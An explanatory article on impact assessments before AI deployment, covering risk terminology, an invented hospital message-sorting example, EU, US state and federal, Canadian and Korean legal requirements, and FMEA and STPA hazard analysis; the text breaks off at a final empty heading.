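# Impact assessments before AI deployment and the safety measures they lead to

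## What an impact assessment before deployment is

An impact assessment of an artificial intelligence (AI) system is a documented study, done before the system goes into use, of the harm it might cause, the people it might harm, and what the organisation responsible will do about it. *Deployment* means putting a system into real use, either by releasing it to the public or by switching it on inside one organisation. Either the *developer*, which builds the model or system, or the *deployer*, which uses it in a particular setting, may do the assessment. In May 2025 two international standards bodies, ISO and IEC, issued joint guidance on the practice, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence (AI) — AI system impact assessment*, which covers both benefits and harms to individuals, groups and society. An assessment normally leads to a decision to deploy the system, change it first,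 or drop it.

### Hazard, harm and risk

Much of the vocabulary of impact assessments comes from product safety. A *hazard* is a property, behaviour or situation that could lead to harm. In a car, the main hazard is speed, because a person without a seat belt keeps moving when the car stops suddenly. *Harm* is the actual damage, such as a head injury from hitting the windscreen. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide for people who write safety standards, counts damage to health, property and the environment as harm. Assessments of AI usually add damage to people's rights and to institutions.

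*Likelihood* is how often assessors expect a harm to occur, and *severity* is how bad it is when it does. *Risk* is the combination of the two. The ISO/IEC safety guide splits likelihood into exposure to the hazard, the occurrence of a hazardous event, and the chance of avoiding or limiting the harm. For a driver, these are time on the road, the frequency of crashes, and protection during a crash. A seat belt affects only the driver's protection, not how often crashes happen.

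*Inherent risk* is the risk before anyone adds new protective measures. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Inherent risk assessment*, guidance for Australian government bodies that plan to use AI, defines it as the risk under standard operating conditions with only the existing controls in place. For example, the inherent risk of driving without a seat belt is the risk in a car that already has brakes, on a road that already has a speed limit. Two assessors who assume different operating conditions or existing controls will get different inherent risks for the same system, so they should write down what they assumed.

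A *mitigation measure* is any change to the system, its use or its surroundings that lowers the likelihood or severity of harm, and *residual risk* is what remains after those measures. According to the US road safety agency NHTSA, a seat belt cuts a front-seat car occupant's risk of fatal injury by 45% and of moderate to critical injury by 50%. If the inherent risk of death over some period were 100 in a million, the residual risk with a belt would be 55 in a million. That remaining risk is substantial: crashes killed 22,713 occupants of passenger vehicles in the United States in 2024, and about half of those whose belt use is known were wearing one. The *Risk Lexicon* (2021) from the UK product safety regulator, OPSS, likewise notes in its definition of mitigation that it can limit harm but does not usually eliminate it.

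### Known residual risk and unknown risk

The risk that a car occupant dies despite wearing a seat belt is a *known residual risk*. Safety agencies have listed the hazard and estimated the risk, and society accepts the remaining risk in return for the use of cars. *Unknown risk* is the part of residual risk that comes from hazards the assessors never listed, so they could not estimate it.

Early seat belts, which crossed only the lap, carried a risk of this kind. Abbas, Hefny and Abu-Zidan (2011), in *Seatbelts and road traffic collision injuries*, explain that a lap belt holds the body at two points and acts as a fulcrum. In a sudden stop the body folds over the belt, which drives force into the lower spine and can crush the organs between spine and strap. Some American physicians were fitting lap belts to their own cars in the 1930s, but according to *A radiographic and physical analysis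 of factors affecting seat belt position*, the first report of "the seatbelt syndrome" came only in 1962, from Garrett and colleagues. Someone assessing lap belts in the 1950s could have estimated the lives saved quite well and still not have listed a broken lower back among the risks.

Once doctors had described the injury, they could measure how often it occurred. Abbas and colleagues cite a study of 117 crash patients in which 12% had belt-shaped bruising. Of the bruised patients, 64% had abdominal injuries, compared with 8.7% of the others. The risk was now known. Belted survivors have more spinal and abdominal injuries than unbelted ones, but it is not clear whether belts cause all of them or whether doctors find more because more belted people live to be examined. The three-point belt adds a chest strap that keeps the upper body from pitching forward, but the older injuries still occur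 with it, and it can also injure the chest.

Here the protective measure itself created the hazard. The ISO/IEC safety guide warns standard-writers to take care that reducing one risk does not introduce another intolerable one. The guide defines "safe" as being "protected from recognized hazards that are likely to cause harm", though the public often takes the word to mean protection from all hazards. A finding that an AI system is safe likewise covers only the hazards on the list. Some unknown risk remains even after thorough work, if only because nobody can test every situation that a system will meet.

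### The steps of an assessment

Published guides divide the work differently. The ISO/IEC safety guide has five steps, from identifying the users to reducing any risk that is not tolerable. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence on general-purpose AI, with advice from more than 30 countries and international organisations. It groups the practices into identifying risk, analysing and evaluating it, mitigating it, and governing the whole process. The ISO/IEC standard on AI assessments has separate clauses for recording, approval and monitoring. Combining these guides gives eight steps, each producing something the next one needs.

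| Step | The work | What it hands on |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Describe the system, its purpose and setting, its users, the people it affects, and foreseeable misuse | A boundary around the system and a list of the people whose harm counts |
| Find hazards | Look for ways in which normal use, failure or misuse could lead to harm | A list of hazards, each with the people it could harm |
| Test | Run the system in conditions close to real use, and try to make it fail | Measurements of how often each problem appears, and sometimes new hazards |
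| Estimate | Judge likelihood and severity from the tests and from other evidence | An inherent risk for each hazard, with the assumptions behind it |
| Choose measures | Select changes to the system, its use or its surroundings | A revised design or plan, with the effect each measure should have |
| Check the measures | Test again with the measures in place | An estimate of residual risk, and any hazards the measures brought in |
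| Decide | Compare the residual risk with what is acceptable and with the expected benefit | Approval, refusal or conditions, and a record of the risks accepted |
| Monitor | Watch the system in real use | Reports of harm and of new hazards, which reopen the earlier steps |

If assessors leave a hazard off the list, they won't test for it, estimate it or propose a measure against it, and the person who decides won't hear of it. Much therefore depends on the first two steps, which are also the easiest to rush. For example, if a court assesses software that scores defendants' risk of reoffending and the scope covers only the software, the assessors will study its arithmetic but may never ask how judges read the score, even though misreading it can do as much damage as a fault in the program.

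In practice, the order of the steps varies. Testers find hazards that nobody had listed, and assessors may have to choose another measure if a check shows that the first does too little. The ISO/IEC safety guide says to repeat the cycle for each hazard until the risk is tolerable. It also allows assessors to estimate a risk by comparison with similar products. This works well for a new car, which has many well-studied predecessors, but a new AI system often has none, so its assessors have to get more of their numbers from tests.

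### Where the practice comes from

American environmental law was the model for all later impact assessments. Congress passed the National Environmental Policy Act in December 1969, and it became law on 1 January 1970. According to *National Environmental Policy Act*, an entry in a legal sourcebook from the Administrative Conference of the United States, the Act was the first federal statute to use the "impact statement". Before a federal agency takes a major action that would significantly affect the environment, the responsible official must write a detailed statement. It covers the expected effects, any unavoidable harm, the alternatives, the balance between short-term use and long-term productivity, and any irreversible commitment of resources. The agency must consult other affected agencies and publish the statement with their comments.

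The act requires an agency to study a project's environmental effects, but the Supreme Court held in 1980 that it does not oblige the agency to favour the environment in its decision. Courts still enforce the duty to study by halting projects whose impact statements are missing or inadequate until the agency complies, and agencies frequently lose these cases.

Clarke (2009), in *Privacy impact assessment*, traces the later practice of privacy impact assessment to environmental statements and to the "technology assessment" that an office of the US Congress practised from 1972 to 1995. By his account, people living with large projects had grown cynical about statements, because a law that requires only a document leaves many ways to win approval for a harmful project. The shift from "statement" to "assessment" moved attention from the document to the process behind it, including consultation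 and review. Privacy impact assessments matured between 1995 and 2005. Clarke distinguishes them from audits because they are carried out before or during development, while an audit examines what has already been done. He also expects them to consider the interests of the people affected and to look for solutions as well as problems.

The AI Now Institute, a research organisation, extended the idea to automated decisions in *Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (Reisman, Schultz and colleagues, 2018). The report proposed that public agencies assess their own systems, open them to outside researchers, tell the public about them before acquiring them, invite comments, and give people a way to challenge a poor assessment or a harmful use. The report called for the first assessment to take place before an agency signs a contract, while it can still negotiate or refuse, and to be renewed on a regular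 schedule, for example every two years.

Agencies can also acquire systems without buying them. The data analysis company Palantir gave its platform to the New Orleans police for free, which made the system less visible to the city council. The city let the arrangement lapse after journalists exposed it. Reisman and colleagues therefore wanted an assessment before deployment regardless of how an agency obtained its system. They also defined a system to include its software, its data, the people who act on its output, and the history of discrimination in the place where it is used. Their definition would exclude a spell-checker in an official's word processor.

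*Co-designing an AI Impact Assessment Report Template* (Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues, 2024) cites a review that found 38 distinct methods had appeared by 2021. They varied widely in topic and format. In 2024 there was still no consensus on what an assessment should contain, although some laws had begun to prescribe one.

### Assessing one use and evaluating a general model

The methods also differ in what they examine. In one main form, the assessor, normally the deployer, examines a single use in a known setting. Under the Digital Transformation Agency guidance, for example, officials rate the likelihood and consequence of each category of risk for one planned use, record their assumptions, and choose the higher rating when they are unsure or disagree. The highest rating in any category becomes the overall rating, so low ratings in seven categories cannot offset a high one in the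 eighth. Bogucka and colleagues report growing agreement that assessments should examine specific uses. This seems right wherever the use is known, because a program that is harmless for summarising meeting notes may be dangerous for summarising drug allergies.

Customers may use the same general-purpose model in schools, banks and clinics. Bengio and colleagues find that deployment across so many sectors makes it hard for developers to understand the full range of applications. This makes comprehensive testing before deployment very difficult, so developers instead evaluate the model itself. In a *capability evaluation*, they test what it can do, especially whether it has abilities that someone could use for serious harm. In *red teaming*, people or programs try to make it fail or cause harm.

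Bengio and colleagues list model evaluation and impact assessment as separate methods, but an evaluation can also lead to safety measures. In 2025 several companies released new models with additional safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Few deployers could run such a test, and a developer that has run one still knows little about how a particular customer's staff will use the model's answers.

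### An invented example: sorting patient messages

In this invented example, a hospital receives 200,000 messages a year from patients and plans to use AI to sort them into urgent and routine. Of these, 1% (2,000 a year) are truly urgent. On an average day, the hospital receives about 550 messages, five or six of them urgent. Nurses now read messages in the order they arrive. Under the plan, they would read the messages sorted as urgent before those sorted as routine.

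One hazard is that the system puts an urgent message in the routine pile. The harm is what the patient suffers because of the delay, and its severity could range from a night of avoidable pain to death. Its likelihood depends on how many of the 2,000 urgent messages the system misplaces and how often the delay harms the patient. Putting routine messages in the urgent pile is also a hazard, because it delays answers to patients who need them quickly.

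The inherent risk is the risk that exists when the AI sorts messages under the hospital's existing procedures, before the hospital adds any new measures. One mitigation measure might be to have a nurse recheck the messages sorted as routine. If the hospital still expects to misplace some urgent messages after that check, and accepts this, those messages are known residual risk.

Overall accuracy is a poor measure of this system because urgent messages are so rare. A program that marked every message as routine would be right 99% of the time but miss all 2,000 urgent ones.

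The hospital is the deployer. The system runs on a general language model from an outside developer, which evaluated the model for dangerous abilities before releasing it. The developer has never seen the messages sent to the hospital. It does not know how the hospital's patients describe chest pain or how long a routine message waits on a Friday night, so the hospital has to find those things out itself.

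## When the law requires an assessment and what it must contain

The 2025 ISO/IEC guidance on AI impact assessments is voluntary unless a contract or a law refers to it. Statutes and government directives impose binding duties, which differ in who must assess, which systems trigger the duty, what the document must contain, who reads it, and whether a bad result can stop the deployment. Under most of them, the organisation that wants to deploy the system judges its own results, and officials can step in only afterwards.

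### High-risk uses in the European Union

Most of the duties in the EU's AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, apply to uses it classes as *high-risk*. According to the European Commission's overview of the law, *AI Act*, these include scoring exams, sorting job applicants' CVs, scoring credit, and serving as a safety component in products such as surgical robots. Annex III of the Act lists the stand-alone uses, and Annex I lists the product laws, such as the one on medical devices.

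Article 9 of the EU AI Act requires the developer of a high-risk system (the "provider" in the Act) to run a documented risk management process for as long as the system exists. The developer must identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and estimate the risks from intended use and foreseeable misuse. It must adopt measures, starting with safer design, that leave only an acceptable level of risk, and revisit the work as data arrive from real use. Before sale, it must test the system against metrics and probabilistic thresholds set in advance. It must also consider whether the system is likely to harm children or other vulnerable groups.

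Article 9 covers only risks that the developer can reasonably reduce through the system's design or by giving users adequate technical information. If an accurate system causes harm because an office has too few staff to check its output, much of that risk lies outside the developer's duty. The article also excludes hazards that nobody could reasonably have foreseen, so unknown risks can remain even when a developer fully complies.

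The developer must draw up technical documentation, which the public does not see, to show national authorities how the system complies. For most Annex III uses, the developer also certifies its own compliance, so a bad result stops a sale only if the developer acts on it or an authority later finds a breach.

Deployers have a separate duty under the EU AI Act's *Article 27*, which requires a *fundamental rights impact assessment* before first use. It binds public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and anyone who uses AI to score people's credit or to price their life or health insurance. Systems that help run critical infrastructure, such as power grids, are exempt. The document has six parts:

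- the process in which the deployer will use the system
- how long and how often it will use it
- the groups of people the system is likely to affect
- the specific harms those groups face
- the arrangements for human oversight
- what the deployer will do if the harms occur, including who is responsible and how people can complain

The last item covers the response once harm has begun. Apart from human oversight, Article 27 does not require the deployer to reduce the risk beforehand, and it sets no level of risk at which the deployer must cancel the deployment. The deployer sends the completed form to the national market surveillance authority, which enforces product rules, but the deployer does not have to wait for approval. Public bodies must also enter a summary in an EU database. A deployer can reuse an earlier assessment for a similar case, and it must update the document when any part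 goes out of date.

Suppose the hospital in the invented example is a public hospital in the EU. Annex III includes systems that triage emergency patients, so the hospital's message sorter might well count as high-risk. The company that built the sorter would do the Article 9 work, and the hospital would write the Article 27 assessment. If the hospital had built the sorter itself on a general model, it would have both duties. The assessment would describe the nurses' recheck of the routine pile and the patients who might wait too long. Article 27 sets no limit on how many of the 2,000 urgent messages a year the sorter may misplace.

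### The postponement to 2027 and 2028

Neither duty applies yet. Most high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them in July 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) explains in its preamble that the technical standards developers need and the national bodies that check compliance were both late. Members of the European Parliament approved the change by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the Parliament's press release *AI Act* (2026). The main dates are now as follows.

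| Date | What begins |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for developers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | The European Commission's power to enforce those duties |
| 2 December 2027 | Articles 9 and 27 for Annex III uses, such as hiring and credit |
| 2 August 2028 | Article 9 for AI in products under Annex I, such as medical devices |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

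The 2030 deadline matters because the duties may never apply to other older systems. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the operative text, applies the duties to a system already in use before the starting date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A bank that starts using a credit-scoring system in November 2027 and never substantially redesigns it never has to write an Article 27 assessment for it.

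The same regulation reduces the paperwork. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees the Act, must produce a questionnaire for Article 27. Deployers can also copy in relevant parts of an assessment they have already done under data protection law.

Many European deployers must carry out that older assessment today. Since 2018 the General Data Protection Regulation has required a *data protection impact assessment* before any use of personal data that is likely to create a high risk for people. The organisation must describe the processing, justify it, and set out the risks and the measures against them. If it finds that a high risk would remain, it must consult the data protection authority before it starts, and the authority can forbid the processing. This is stricter than Article 27, which requires only a notification.

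The regulation also strengthens enforcement where the same company makes both a general model and the system built on it. The AI Office alone will supervise such a company, with exceptions for areas such as policing and product safety. The office can enter business premises, order access to the system, and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of the company's average daily income or turnover. If the system is high-risk and needs an outside check before sale, the AI Office is responsible for that check.

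### General models with systemic risk

*EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*, by the law firm Steptoe, notes that the postponement did not affect the most capable general models. The Act imposes extra duties on models with *systemic risk*, meaning models capable enough to cause serious harm across the EU market or society. It presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations.

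The EU AI Act's *Article 55* requires the developers of these models to evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, and to assess and reduce systemic risks. They must also report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and intrusion. *Recital 114*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, calls for evaluations, particularly before the first release, and allows either internal or outside testers. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) notes that the Commission had to wait a year, until August 2026, to enforce these duties.

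Article 55 is short, and most of the detail is in a voluntary code. *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), the code's safety chapter for general-purpose AI (GPAI), describes the process from identifying risks to deciding whether to release a model. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists four risks that signatories must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

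For each of these risks, a company must define measurable tiers of model capability, including at least one that the model has not reached. It must say in advance how it will use the tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable, and leave a safety margin for errors such as tests that failed to reveal the model's full ability. The company may proceed only if it finds the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must hold back or restrict the model, add protective measures, and repeat the assessment.

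Before release the company sends the AI Office a *Model Report*. This must contain:

- a detailed justification for why the risks are acceptable, and the foreseeable conditions under which it would no longer hold
- all evaluation results relevant to the systemic risks, with an account of how the company ran and scored each test
- at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation
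- the safety measures and their limitations
- any available reports from outside evaluators

The random samples are useful because they let officials check whether a score reflects what the model did. The code also calls for independent outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company cannot find a qualified evaluator. The public sees less than officials do, since signatories publish summaries of their reports only "as necessary", according to the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*. Signing the code does not prove compliance with the Act, and a company that does not sign must show the Commission another adequate way of complying.

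The company does not need the AI Office's approval to release the model. Under Article 93 of the EU AI Act, the Commission can later ask a developer to reduce a risk if the Commission's own evaluation of the model has raised serious and substantiated concern. It can also ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. These are formally requests, but a developer that ignores one risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

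### Colorado's repealed duty

In May 2024 Colorado became the first American state to pass a comprehensive AI law. According to LawFuel's *Colorado's AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado's AI Act* (2026), the law covered "high-risk" systems used in important decisions in areas such as jobs, housing, health care and insurance. Deployers would have had to run a risk management programme, complete an annual impact assessment and take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. The assessment would have covered the system's purpose, its foreseeable risks of discrimination and the steps taken against them, its data, its performance and limitations, and the plan for monitoring it. The state attorney general could have demanded a copy.

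Colorado's AI law never took effect. The legislature had already delayed it to June 2026 when xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued on 9 April. According to Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026), a legal guide, xAI argued that the law was unconstitutionally vague and violated free speech. The US Department of Justice joined the case, arguing that a duty to reduce algorithmic discrimination violates equal protection. Proskauer's *Major Developments Put Colorado's AI Law on Ice Ahead of Implementation* reports that a court blocked enforcement on 27 April. On 14 May the governor signed a replacement, SB 26-189.

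The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) replaced the earlier risk programmes, impact assessments and duty of reasonable care with disclosure requirements, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026). The bill applies when a computer's output affects the outcome of a decision about a person's education, job, home, loan, insurance, health care or public benefits, and is more than a trivial factor in that decision. Developers must tell deployers about the system's intended uses, training data, limitations and known risks. Deployers must tell people that they use such a system. After an unfavourable decision, deployers have 30 days to explain the system's part in it, and they must offer a human review on request "to the extent commercially reasonable".

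The developer has to disclose only the risks and harmful uses it knows about. A developer that has not looked for risks may now have little to disclose, whereas the 2024 act would have made deployers look for foreseeable ones. The new rights help individuals contest decisions one at a time, but they are less likely to reveal a pattern, such as a higher error rate for one group, because a rejected applicant sees only one case.

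SB 26-189 applies from 1 January 2027, though Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warns that the xAI case could delay it. As of mid-2026, the attorney general had agreed not to enforce either the old law or its replacement until the court rules on xAI's request for an injunction, which xAI has 28 days to file after the attorney general issues detailed rules. For the law's first three years, the attorney general must also give companies 60 days to correct an alleged violation before taking action, according to McDermott's *Colorado AI bill signed after predecessor's enforcement blocked*.

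### Frontier models in California and New York

California's SB 53, passed in 2025, covers developers that have used more than 10^26 computing operations to train a model. It places its main duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish a framework explaining how they test for catastrophic risk, how they use the results to decide whether to deploy, and when they apply safeguards. The act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that one incident of certain kinds, such as an AI-assisted biological attack, will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage.

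By the time a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessment and say to what extent outside evaluators took part. It must send summaries of the risks from models it uses internally to the state's Office of Emergency Services.

According to *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), companies hold much of the technical knowledge, so the law lets them design their own risk management, requires them to disclose the evidence, and gives public bodies the power to verify it. The paper presents the law as a first step that should produce evidence for later policy.

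Under SB 53, a large developer that breaks its own published framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which gives cautious companies a reason to promise less. The law gives no official the power to block a release. Singer and colleagues say California still has to decide, among other things, how detailed the frameworks must be.

The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 would have forbidden large developers to deploy a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor signed the act in December 2025 and agreed with legislators on amendments that replaced the ban with disclosure duties similar to California's, starting in 2027. According to Singer and colleagues, Illinois has also followed California's model.

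### Rules and voluntary tests in the US federal government

A White House budget office memorandum of April 2025, M-25-21, requires federal agencies to assess their own *high-impact* AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. Before deploying such a system, an agency must test it and write an impact assessment that covers the system's purpose and expected benefit, the quality of its data, its effects on privacy and civil rights, its costs, and the plan for reassessing it. Someone in the agency who did not work on the system must review the assessment, and an official must accept the risk. If the agency cannot meet these requirements, it must stop using the system unless the agency's chief AI officer grants a waiver. This consequence is firmer than what Article 27 provides, although the agency applies it to itself.

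Federal law places no comparable duty on private developers. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the White House completed a framework in August 2026 for testing whether advanced models can carry out cyberattacks. An executive order of 2 June had called for the framework. The tests are meant to happen before a model's wider release, but the government can only invite companies to take part, so a developer that expects a bad result can decline.

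### Canada and South Korea

Canada's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* has applied to federal departments since 2019. Before launching a system that makes or supports decisions about people, a department fills in a questionnaire that places the system in one of four impact levels, and it publishes the results. Higher levels bring more duties, such as outside review and a final decision by a human. As first adopted, the directive also required the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers, to approve any system at the highest level before it could operate, which gave a body outside the department an unusual power to stop a deployment in advance.

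South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026. Companies that offer high-impact AI, for example in health care or lending, must make an effort to assess its effects on fundamental rights beforehand. This is weaker than a firm duty, but public bodies must give preference to assessed products, so companies that sell to the state have a commercial reason to do an assessment. Developers of the largest models must also identify and reduce risks throughout a model's life.

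### Proposals for outside testing and approval

By late 2026, several American proposals would have given the judgement to outside assessors instead of the developer. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) gives the main argument for them, which is that outside assessors have fewer conflicts of interest than a company's own staff and bring a wider range of expertise.

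The proposals differ in how much they would require. Under California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, the state would license private bodies to certify AI models. Certification would be voluntary, but developers that chose it would gain a defence against some lawsuits over harm. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on extreme risks from technology, published a much stricter plan on 4 December 2026. Its *AI Threat Prevention Act* would require independent safety testing before companies use or deploy AI systems that could enable cyberattacks, help build chemical or biological weapons, or evade human control. Because the requirement covers use as well as deployment, a company could not avoid testing by keeping a model in-house. The act would also ban the most dangerous systems.

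Dario Amodei, the head of the AI developer Anthropic, outlined legislation for the leading developers in "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2" (November 2026). It would include mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators stationed inside the companies, and government power to block risky training. A company would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause.

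Axios reported in December 2026 that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called this plan "regulatory capture". The objection is that such rules favour incumbents. Testing, documentation and legal advice cost roughly the same for a large company as for a small one, so a leading developer can absorb costs that would keep a new rival out. The leading developer may also have written the rules to fit what it already does.

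The rules can exempt smaller companies from some requirements. SB 53 reserves its main duties for developers with revenue above $500 million, and the EU code lets small and medium-sized companies submit less detailed reports. These exemptions work well for a start-up that builds products on someone else's model, but they help less when a new company trains its own frontier model, because it faces the full costs just as it begins to compete with the leaders. Public funding for the tests would reduce that problem, and independent assessors could design the tests so that the leading developers do not set their own standard.

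The Center for Democracy and Technology sees benefits in outside assessment, but warns that evaluations that reliably measure what assessors intend are notoriously difficult to build, and that experts agree little on which risks matter most. If a licence depended on an unreliable test, regulators could approve a dangerous model or keep a harmless one off the market.

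## Finding hazards by analysing the system and consulting the people affected

The EU AI Act requires developers to identify foreseeable risks but does not prescribe a method. Assessors first have to decide what the system includes. They can then analyse its parts, compare it with lists and records of past harm, and consult the people who will use it or be affected by it.

### Where to draw the boundary

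Assessors can examine a model alone, the product built around it, or the product together with its users and the institution that runs it. For the hospital's message sorter, the choice decides which hazards they can find:

- If they study only the model, they might find that it misreads unusual descriptions, such as a patient who calls chest pain "a tight belt".
- If they study the product, they might also find that the software cuts off long messages, so a symptom in the last line never reaches the model.
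- If they include the hospital, they might also find that patients learn which words get a fast answer and start adding them to every message.

More testing of the model would not reveal the cut-off messages, because the model may correctly sort the text it receives. Bogucka and colleagues note that some existing assessments cover a model and others a system or service, and that the final reports typically mention actual uses only briefly.

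Assessors can set the boundary by writing down the conditions under which the system should work. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, borrows this idea from self-driving cars, where engineers call the description an *operational design domain*. For the hospital, the conditions might be adult patients, messages in English, and at least two nurses on duty. Assessors can then find hazards by asking what happens when each condition doesn't hold, such as when a parent writes about a baby, a message arrives in Polish, or one of the two nurses calls in sick.

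Khlaaf argues that most audits of algorithms check general properties without such a description. Without one, a general-purpose model has too many possible uses for auditors to evaluate its risks, so deployers should also search for hazards in their own setting.

A wider boundary takes more time to analyse, and assessors need access to people outside the technical team. At a minimum, the boundary should include whoever acts on the system's output. In the hospital, that means the nurses and the managers who decide how many nurses there are.

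### Failure mode and effects analysis

Engineers have used *failure mode and effects analysis* (FMEA) since the 1940s. The analysts list the parts of a system, or the steps of a process, and the ways each could go wrong, called *failure modes*. For each failure mode, they record the effect, the cause, and any existing control that would catch it. They also score the failure modes to rank them.

A few standard prompts help analysts think of the ways a step can fail. The sorter could stop working altogether. It could work only partly and miss some urgent messages. It could do too much and mark half of all messages as urgent. Or it could do something nobody intended, such as favouring patients who write fluently over sicker patients.

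FMEA is normally a team exercise. In *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment* (Gilmore and Rowbottom, 2021), a team of seven at a British cancer centre analysed radiotherapy for lung cancer. The members identified and scored failure modes on their own, then met to agree on a final list of 36. Working alone first makes one confident speaker less likely to steer the group.

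For the hospital's sorter, the analysts might list five steps: the patient sends a message, the software passes the text to the model, the model sorts it, a nurse opens it, and the nurse responds. One entry for the third step could look like this:

| Part of the entry | What the analysts write |
|---|---|
| Step | The model sorts a message as urgent or routine |
| Failure mode | It sorts an urgent message as routine |
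| Effect | The patient waits behind other messages while the illness gets worse |
| Cause | The patient describes a heart attack as indigestion |
| Existing control | A nurse recognises the problem on opening the message, perhaps the next day |

This hazard is easy to find with FMEA because the failure happens within a single step. The last row also shows that the only existing control may take effect too late.

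Khlaaf considers FMEA unsuitable for AI. Engineers developed it for hardware, whose parts break at random and at measurable rates. Software fails systematically, because a design flaw produces the same failure whenever the right conditions occur. FMEA also examines parts separately, so it can miss harm that arises from their interactions when every part works. This is the more serious problem when the aim is to find hazards. The lack of known failure rates mainly weakens the scores, because analysts can list a failure without knowing how often it happens.

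### System-theoretic process analysis

*System-theoretic process analysis* (STPA) addresses that problem. The engineer Nancy Leveson based it on the view that most accidents in complex, software-heavy systems come from unsafe interactions between components that each work as designed. In *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) describe STPA as systematic, exhaustive and tedious. The following steps apply it to the hospital.

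1. *List the losses*, meaning the outcomes that nobody will accept. Here, a patient's illness gets worse because an answer came too late. *A prospective hazard analysis of real‐time adaptive helical tomotherapy*, a study of a radiation treatment, lists four losses: harm to the patient from treatment, other harm to patients, staff or visitors, damage to equipment, and damage to the department's reputation.
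2. *List the hazards* that could lead to a loss. Here, an urgent message stays unread for too long.
3. *Map who controls what*, and what information each controller gets back. Managers set the nurses' shifts. The sorter sets the reading order. Nurses choose which message to open. Suppose managers also receive a weekly report on how fast nurses answer messages in the urgent pile.
4. *Find the control actions that could become unsafe.* *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025), which applies STPA to products built on machine learning, uses a checklist for this. An action can be absent, incorrect, badly timed, out of order, too long, or stopped too early.
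5. *Explain how the unsafe action could come about.* STPA calls this explanation a *loss scenario*.

One entry could begin with the managers' control over shifts. The unsafe action is cancelling the Saturday shift for reading the routine pile. In the loss scenario, the managers' weekly report shows that nurses answer urgent messages within the hour but has no figure for the routine pile, so the Saturday shift looks unnecessary. An urgent message that the sorter puts in that pile by mistake on Friday evening then waits until Monday.

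The sorter is no less accurate than before, and the managers acted sensibly on the information they had. An FMEA team could have found this hazard by listing "managers set shifts" as a step, but few people would think of staffing as a step in sorting messages. An STPA team could also find the misplaced message, by treating the sorter as a controller that gives an incorrect instruction. The methods differ mainly in what analysts look at first. *Systematic review of prospective hazard analysis in radiation therapy* likewise finds that FMEA and STPA focus on distinct aspects of risk and can identify different causes.

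### A trial of both methods on image generators

In *Beyond the ML Model*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2023) carried out an early trial of FMEA and STPA on AI that makes images from text, to see whether methods designed for machinery could also find social and ethical harm. They held workshops with 15 artists from six countries who used such systems in their work, and interviewed eight industry experts who had developed or evaluated them. They then applied both methods, unaltered, to three parts of the system's life.

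| What the researchers analysed | Failure modes (FMEA) | Unsafe control actions (STPA) |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing the training data | 22 | 22 |
| Combining the image model with filters in a product | 14 | 16 |
| A filmmaker using the product for a client | 11 | 9 |

The analysis found different hazards for each boundary. When developers prepare the data, they remove text that isn't in English. Both methods showed that this filter might also remove new English words. Such words often come from marginalised groups, so artists from those groups might find that the finished product doesn't recognise these words. Rismani and colleagues judged that 12 of the 22 failure modes at this stage had clear social or ethical implications.

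The product contained at least three models, one to screen the user's request, one to make the image, and one to screen the result. FMEA found two hazards that a study of the image model alone would have missed. The request filter might not recognise Arabic written in Latin letters, and in the filmmaker's work, an artist might pick an image that harms a particular audience.

STPA also found hazards in how people worked together. The team responsible for ethics might send its filtering requirements too late for the product team to use them. The product team might also never see the results from the filter that screens finished images, and so misconfigure the image model. Companies usually keep such problems confidential, so an assessor is unlikely to learn of them from published research.

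The trial shows that both methods can find social harms, even without details of the model. This weakens Khlaaf's objection to FMEA somewhat, at least when analysts list the steps of a process instead of the parts of a machine. The trial can't show how many hazards either method missed, because the researchers did not try to be exhaustive and nobody knows how many there were.

It is also a poor comparison of the two methods. The same author led all six analyses, each of which took 10 to 12 hours, so an idea from one could easily carry over to another. None of the researchers had ten years of experience in safety engineering. The artists had all chosen to work with image generators, so the workshops left out artists who refused to use them.

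### How far two analyses agree

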